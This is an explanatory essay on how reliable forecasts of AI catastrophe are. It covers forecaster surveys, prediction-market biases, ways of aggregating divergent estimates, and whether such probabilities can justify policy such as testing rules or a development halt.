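Long-range forecasters can also miscalculate how risk accumulates over many years. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A forecaster would get 100% by adding up the yearly chances, or 1% by using the yearly chance for the whole century.

Tetlock and colleagues compared people's 5-year forecasts with their forecasts for longer periods. The compounding formula fitted the answers better than simple addition did, but most people whose 5-year estimate was 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate.

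The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel passes this test because its median forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply a nearly constant yearly risk. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong for every date, and there is no strong reason to expect the yearly risk from AI to stay constant.

### Old forecasts of technology

It is hard to measure the accuracy of technology forecasts by checking old ones against what happened. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are too vague to score, while others are precise but the information needed to check them is secret, hard to find or no longer collected.

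One of its examples is a 1975 forecast that a network of relay satellites would handle data "at gigabit rates" by 2000. A checker would have to find the technical records and decide whether a rate slightly below a gigabit counts. Another example is a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. It reached a little over 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 3% too high.

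The population forecast is easy to check because governments count people, and it was fairly accurate because population changes slowly. Forecasts that survive long enough to be scored probably tend to have both advantages, so a good record on them would be weak evidence of accuracy on sudden events that no agency measures.

People have been forecasting AI progress since the Dartmouth conference launched the field in the 1950s. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Forecasting AI Progress* that most early attempts weren't very effective. Some were far too optimistic. In 1965, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

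Chess was an exception. For the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. They correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that forecasters usually fail because they predict something as broad as "machine intelligence", which has no comparable rating. The chess forecast is less impressive because it looked only two years ahead, but it shows the value of a long series of measurements, which doesn't exist for AI catastrophe.

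### The AI surveys and the standing panel

Surveys of AI researchers also include nearer milestones, which give some idea of how accurate their forecasts are. Researchers in the 2016 survey were too cautious about language. Their median forecast was that AI would write good high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022. They were too optimistic about robots, expecting a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. Respondents to the 2023 survey were still forecasting when that would happen.

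The only evidence so far for the larger milestones is how much the forecasts have moved. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus forecasts for general AI have gone from about 50 years away to about five. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for machines doing every task has come closer in every wave.

Dramatic news can justify a large revision, but a long run of revisions in the same direction is suspicious. Forecasters who expect next year's news to make their predicted date earlier should have moved it already. The pattern suggests that the earlier forecasts put the date too late, although the recent ones may put it too early. But the surveys have produced only three revisions, and different people replied each time.

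None of this shows whether researchers' 5% or 10% estimates of extinction or disempowerment are too high or too low. Faster progress gives people less time to prepare, which could increase the danger, but someone who was wrong about the timing can still be right about how well people will cope.

The standing panel will eventually provide better evidence, but many of its short-term questions are still open. For example, the FBI won't publish its cybercrime figures for 2026 until 2027, and the catastrophe forecast with the nearest end date runs to 2030.

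### Markets against polls

A fair comparison of prediction markets and polls requires people of similar ability to answer the same questions at the same time. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports such a comparison from two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, in which more than 2,400 people made forecasts on 261 questions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to markets or to polls, where they stated probabilities and received Brier scores.

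Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. However, polls of people working in teams beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for systematic bias. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions, when the outcome was furthest away. That is mildly encouraging for tournaments on AI risk, though "long-running" in this study meant months rather than decades.

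Other comparisons are less fair. Part of the evidence that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts comes from comparing the superforecasters with a market that the analysts ran among themselves. Internal markets often have too little trading to work well. The questions also covered the whole world, so many analysts were answering outside their specialism. Election markets have predicted results better than opinion polls long before the vote, but polls ask people how they will vote, not who they think will win.

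It is unclear whether the new exchanges do better. The Asterisk essay, whose author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, found too few shared questions to compare Kalshi and Polymarket with Metaculus or Manifold. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate. In shorter markets, the relationship wasn't statistically significant. In the categories that remained after the author excluded sports and others he considered useless, accuracy improved until early 2025 and then stopped improving.

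If trading volume matters most for distant events, markets on AI catastrophe have the worst combination, with very distant events and hardly any traders.

### What does a low price mean?

Gamblers have long paid too much for unlikely outcomes. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 20,000 horse races in which bettors overestimated the chances of unlikely winners and underestimated those of the favourites. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias. It may arise because people enjoy the chance of a large win or because they misjudge small probabilities.

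Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, looked for the bias in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, covering 429,000 contracts up to the end of 2025. If p is the price and P is the true frequency of the event, he fits

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p)).

If a = 0 and b = 1, prices match how often events happen. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so contracts on unlikely events cost too much and contracts on likely events cost too little.

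On Kalshi, b averaged 0.99 across subjects and trade sizes in the last hour before a contract closed, and 1.32 when the close was more than a month away. The table gives Kalshi's figures by subject. Its last column applies the formula, without the term a, to a price of 10 cents.

| Subject | b, one to two days before closing | b, more than a month before | True chance implied by 10 cents, more than a month before |
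|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.73 | 2.2% |
| Sports | 1.08 | 1.74 | 2.1% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.21 | 1.36 | 4.8% |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.37 | 4.7% |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.20 | 6.7% |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 0.96 | 10.8% |

Political prices were the least reliable at nearly every stage. On Kalshi, large political trades were made at prices even further from the true frequencies, which is surprising if people who bet more know more. Le found no robust evidence of this pattern on Polymarket.

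The large number of trades makes these figures look more precise than they are, because many trades concern the same event. Kalshi's political trades, for example, covered only 850 events. When Le accounted for this, the standard errors were about 50 times as large as if every trade had been independent, and roughly half of the variation in b was noise.

These results don't apply directly to AI catastrophe. Le left out prices below 5 cents, because at that level a one-cent change greatly affects the formula. His longest category is "more than a month", which is very short compared with the time to 2100. Kalshi's lowest price is 1 cent, so its traders couldn't express a 0.4% risk.

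If the average pattern continued below 5 cents, a 3-cent price more than a month ahead would mean a true chance of about 1%, or about 0.2% using the figure for politics. A correction of that size would close most of the gap between the AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk.

Parlays, which are bets that several things will all happen, have a similar problem. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that parlays on different games on Kalshi cost more than the prices of their parts multiplied together. Many AI catastrophe scenarios are also chains of events, so traders might overprice them too. But a price above the product of the separate chances could be correct for these scenarios, because one step towards catastrophe can make the next more likely, whereas separate games are roughly independent.

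### How many unlikely events would it take?

Suppose one forecaster gives every event on a list a 1% chance and another gives each a 3% chance. Each event that doesn't happen favours the first forecaster by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02 to 1. It takes about 54 of these to offset one event that does happen, which favours the second forecaster by 3 to 1.

If the true chance is 1%, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the first forecaster grows on average by

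0.99 ln(0.99/0.97) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.03) = 0.0092

per event. Reaching odds of 20 to 1, whose logarithm is 3.0, therefore takes about 325 events. If the true chance is 3%, the second forecaster needs about 228.

Those are averages, and chance could easily make the less accurate forecaster look better. The list needs about 525 events to keep the chance of choosing the wrong forecaster to 5% or less, whichever one is right. About 5 of those events should happen if the 1% forecaster is right, and about 16 if the 3% forecaster is. An observer would choose the 1% forecaster if 9 or fewer happened and the 3% forecaster if 10 or more did.

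The 525 events also have to be independent. Under the formula for correlated errors in groups of AI models, 525 events with a correlation of 0.01 between every pair would be equivalent to about 84 independent ones. Questions about AI are probably far more correlated than that, as the four benchmark results were.

Given enough time, an organiser could collect forecasts of 525 unlikely events from unrelated subjects, such as coups, bank failures and earthquakes, and check whether events a forecaster rates at 1% happen about 1% of the time. The reliability of the forecaster's AI catastrophe estimate would still depend on how far that skill carries over.

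## Why do the estimates differ so widely, and should policy use them?

Published estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe run from almost nothing to near certainty, and track records can't yet show which to trust. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists the estimates of five well-known people, from more than 0% for Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, to more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. These estimates don't all refer to the same event or deadline. The campaign group PauseAI has published a longer list, in which some estimates are for an AI takeover, others are for extinction, and Geoffrey Hinton's is for extinction within 30 years if nobody regulates AI. PauseAI warns that many of the estimates have no deadline.

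Deadlines can also change as people repeat a forecast. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk quotes him correctly but then restates the forecast as more than 10% by 2030. At a constant yearly risk, 10% over ten years implies about 4.4% by the end of 2030.

### Separating the causes

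Each row of this table changes one feature of a forecast and keeps the others as similar as possible.

| What changes | What stays the same | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event: extinction or catastrophe | Superforecasters in 2022, AI as the cause, by 2100 | 0.38% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Deadline: 2030 or 2100 | Standing panel in 2026, AI catastrophe | 0.3% | 5% | 17 |
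| Respondents: superforecasters or AI experts | 2022 tournament, extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Assumption: slow or rapid AI progress | Standing panel in 2026, AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Format: "1 in X" or a percentage | College graduates, extinction from AI by 2100 | 1 in 30 million | 2% | 600,000 |

The answer format has by far the largest effect, although the people who answered "1 in X" had also just read examples of rare events. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that at least one of the two answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

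Adjusting two estimates to the same event and deadline usually narrows the gap between them without closing it. The Irish Times contrasts the superforecasters' 2.1% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 with a 2023 estimate by nine forecasters, who gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. At a constant yearly risk, 30.5% by 2200 is about 15% by 2100. That is half the original figure but still seven times the superforecasters' estimate, even though it is for a deadlier event.

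People also disagree when they answer the same question in the same month. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, gives the quartiles of AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more, which is 48 times as high. The medians of the experts and the superforecasters differed only by a factor of eight, so you can infer fairly little about someone's answer from their group.

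Part of the remaining difference comes from multiplying uncertain steps. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he saw six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. If extinction from AI also takes six steps, someone who gives each step a one-in-three chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 0.14%, and someone who gives each a three-in-four chance arrives at 18%. Neither is close to certain about any single step, yet their answers differ by a factor of 130. That is nearly as large as the gap between the sceptics (0.12%) and the worried group (20%) in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

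The INSEAD working paper *Why They Disagree*, which analyses debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, classifies the disputed premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. Asking everyone the same question removes the definitional disputes, and evidence may settle some of the factual ones by 2030. Most of the remaining gap comes from causal disputes, such as whether a very capable AI would have reasons to harm people and whether governments would stop it. Moral disputes shouldn't affect probability estimates, though they affect what people want to do about the risk.

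### How should different answers be combined?

A minister who wants a single number from the sceptics and the worried group could take the arithmetic mean of 0.12% and 20%, which is about 10%. Another common method is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.0012 and 0.25. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives 0.0173, and converting back gives

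0.0173 / 1.0173 = 1.7%.

The two methods give answers that differ by a factor of six, from the same pair of forecasts.

The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the arithmetic mean is suitable when one group is right and nobody knows which. If each group has a 50% chance of being right, the probability of a catastrophe is half of 0.12% plus half of 20%, or about 10%. Someone who gave the worried group only a 10% chance of being right would get 2.1%.

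Using the geometric mean means treating both forecasts as evidence, and an extreme forecast as a sign that the forecaster knows something. One commenter on the post simulated forecasters who follow the same stream of news but stop at random times. Those with more extreme forecasts had usually seen more of the news, and the geometric mean did better. Commenters also report that it has done better on Metaculus questions with known answers. But the two groups in 2023 had spent eight weeks sharing their evidence, so it is doubtful that the sceptics' very low forecasts reflect information that the other side lacked.

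A single extreme estimate can distort both the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which is far too high. The geometric mean is vulnerable to very low estimates. One sceptic in the 2023 project put the risk at 0.0000001%, and combining that with an estimate of 20% gives 0.0016%. People's answers can change by a factor of 600,000 with the format of the question, so a result that depends this heavily on how small one person's estimate is is hard to trust.

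The arithmetic mean is usually the better starting point for weighing costs against benefits, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that means are misleading when estimates span several orders of magnitude. Bates wrote the essay for a contest that treated 7% and 35% as error bars. Bates's best estimate is 1.6%, but the essay emphasises that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

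Even if the risk is probably low, the overall probability of a catastrophe can be much higher. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 30%. The overall probability is then 12.6%, and a government that can't tell which figure is right should plan for 12.6%.

Most surveys report a median, which can hide a divided group. If 11 people say 0.12% and 11 say 20%, the median is about 10%, which nobody believes. One more person in either group would move the median to that group's estimate. Publishing the quartiles would reveal the split. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median was 10% and the quartiles were 1% and 25%. The commentator Richard Hanania concludes from this spread that the field can't agree on anything.

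### The case against using the numbers

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction from AI. They republished the essay in October 2026 because they think the newer estimates are no more rigorous.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they include. Extinction from AI has no such reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely it is that anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

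Another way is to calculate the risk from a model. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can estimate how rare the large ones are, and they can use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact it would take to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a validated model like this for AI.

The remaining way is to point to a good track record, but a record on common events is weak evidence of accuracy on rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the two forecast different events, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under a logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion under the Brier score.

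Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred. A test in which both answer the same questions about rare events would be far quicker. If every event had a true chance of one in a million, about 300 independent events would be enough to favour the accurate forecaster by 20 to 1 over someone who always said 1%. If the other forecaster always said one in 10,000, it would take about 32,000 events, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about very small risks. Skill at forecasting other rare events also might not carry over to AI.

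Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of how forecasts are scored. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% if the event then happens, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. But they explain in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean of the range. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 10% are equally likely to be right should say about 5%, which is also the correct figure for a bet. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. That is a defensible rule for passing laws, but it doesn't help estimate the risk.

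They object only to using the estimates in policy. In the new preface, AI as Normal Technology discloses that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel and considers it extremely valuable. They also accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs. But they argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who bans companies from releasing open models has to explain the ban to those who lose by it, and can't do so by citing forecasters' estimate of 3%.

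Harford argues that even an accurate number may not help. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that forecast how much computing power the world would want in the 1980s and 1990s. The forecast might have been perfect, but the company needed to know that people would want that power in laptops and game consoles. Likewise, a regulator who knew that the risk was exactly 5% still wouldn't know whether to guard against engineered viruses or a loss of control over AI. Harford is more hopeful about forecasts of smaller disasters, because people can observe those and perhaps learn about the larger ones.

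The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks forecasts can also do harm. She argues that predictions influence events and often become self-fulfilling or self-defeating, according to the description of her podcast interview *Prophecy and Prediction*. She told The Irish Times that panic over doom forecasts raises the risk, because frightened people may freeze or hand power to whoever promises safety. The article gives no evidence for this, and some of the worried participants in the 2023 project lowered their estimates because public attention to AI risk had grown. Véliz also says forecasts vary because "we are clueless", yet she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is itself a judgement about the size of the risk.

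### Does every decision imply a probability?

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus replies that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too, but in words. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, and the product manager asks by how much. Aryeh Englander makes a similar objection in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He says that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

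Arithmetic supports the idea that decisions imply probabilities. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth. One of the thresholds on the Forecasting Research Institute's AI dashboard implies a value of $2.2 million per death. At that rate, a catastrophe that killed 800 million people would be a loss of $1,760 trillion, and the rule would be worth its cost if the risk were above about 0.006%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower, unless it doubts that the rule would work.

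Governments therefore have to take some view of the risk, but this doesn't make the published estimates more accurate. The mathematician Olle Häggström, whose position is between the two sides, declines to calculate a probability because he thinks no model is precise enough. He warns readers not to conclude from this that the risk is low.

A commenter on a post by Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, suggests first working out how high the risk must be to justify a particular policy, then asking whether it is above that level. This is often easier than estimating the risk. For the $10 billion rule, a forecaster only has to say whether the risk is above 0.006%.

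### Do 2% and 17% call for the same action?

A reader of Hanania's article thinks a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, since in either case people should try to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* quotes a sceptic in the 2023 project who similarly saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die.

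Whether they are right depends on the policy's cost. Suppose testing rules for AI cost $100 billion and cut the risk by 20%, while a long halt to AI development costs $100 trillion, including the lost benefits, and cuts the risk by 80%. With the same $1,760 trillion loss, the table shows each policy's benefit minus its cost, in trillions of dollars.

| Risk of catastrophe | Testing rules | Halt |
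|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | −99 |
| 2% | 7 | −72 |
| 17% | 60 | 139 |

The testing rules are worth having at every level of risk in the table, so people who disagree about the risk can still agree on them. The halt is a very bad option at 2% and the best one at 17%. It becomes better than the testing rules at about 9.5%, between the panel's estimate of 5% and the 12% estimate from the tournament's AI experts.

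A range of estimates can therefore justify cheap policies, but it can't settle whether to adopt expensive ones. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that are compatible with many estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. Englander adds that such policies should also help if the risk is high. Testing rules that cut a 17% risk to 13.6% would still leave a lot of danger.

The reader and the sceptic would also be right about the halt if the loss were so large that it justified any sacrifice to prevent it. Some people think it is, because extinction would prevent the lives of all future generations. On that view, even a one-in-a-billion risk could justify a halt, and there would be no point in asking forecasters for a number. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe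 in God.

### Can a trend help if the level is wrong?

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the 2022 tournament because a repeat might produce different numbers. The Metaculus product manager considers this a strength, because forecasts should change with the news. In December 2021, the Metaculus forecast gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. It was 45% on 28 January 2022 and jumped to 70% overnight on 11 February, while some news outlets were still saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

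A trend in the estimates can be informative even if their level is wrong. If a panel always exaggerates the risk fivefold, a rise from 5% to 10% still means the risk has doubled. But this holds only if the exaggeration stays constant, which requires asking much the same people the same question each time. The standing panel comes close to this, unlike the AI Impacts surveys or the dashboard of AI forecasts.

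Even a real trend in the estimates shows only that forecasters have changed their minds. Before the invasion of Ukraine, forecasters could watch Russian troops gathering at the border. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such direct sign and could be reacting to a frightening news story.

Stating risks as numbers makes mistakes easier to find. The product manager imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a major cyberattack carried out with AI, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers contradict each other, because 1% of one in a thousand is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have noticed the contradiction if the same person had called the risk "negligible" and said it would become "worrying" after an attack.

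### Forecasts that already include the response

A forecaster who expects governments to act will give a lower estimate than one who doesn't. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 10% without strict regulation and 1% with it. One thinks there is a 90% chance of strict regulation and the other thinks there is a 20% chance. Their forecasts are

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

and

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%.

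They agree completely about the technology, and their whole disagreement is about politics.

If a government reads the first forecast, decides that 1.9% is too low to worry about, and drops its plans to regulate, the risk becomes 10%. The forecast can't support that decision, because it was low only on the assumption that the government would regulate. Another reader of Hanania's article calls this kind of argument obviously invalid. People could easily make the same mistake with real forecasts, since some members of the standing panel expect early disasters to lead to protective rules. The panel's 5% for 2100 is therefore no reason to think such rules are unnecessary.

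A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that probabilities are useless for AI risk because there is no way to define the risk without human intervention. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. Analysts avoid this mistake by estimating the risk as if nobody would intervene, and for climate change they can estimate what would happen if nobody tried to cut emissions. The commenter sees no such baseline for AI, because AI would not exist without human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them.

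To judge a particular law, a government needs to compare the risk with and without it, and both estimates can include whatever companies would do anyway. A survey could ask for the risk if no country passes any new AI law after a given date, and again if a specified law is in force. People's answers would still partly reflect what the law's passage revealed about the world. For example, governments might sign a treaty only when AI is visibly dangerous. The question should therefore tell people to assume that everything except the law is the same in both cases.

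High forecasts can also mislead by prompting action that makes them look wrong. If a forecast of 8.2% persuades a government to regulate, and regulation cuts the risk to 1%, there will probably be no catastrophe. People may then conclude that the forecaster was an alarmist, even if the warning prevented a disaster.
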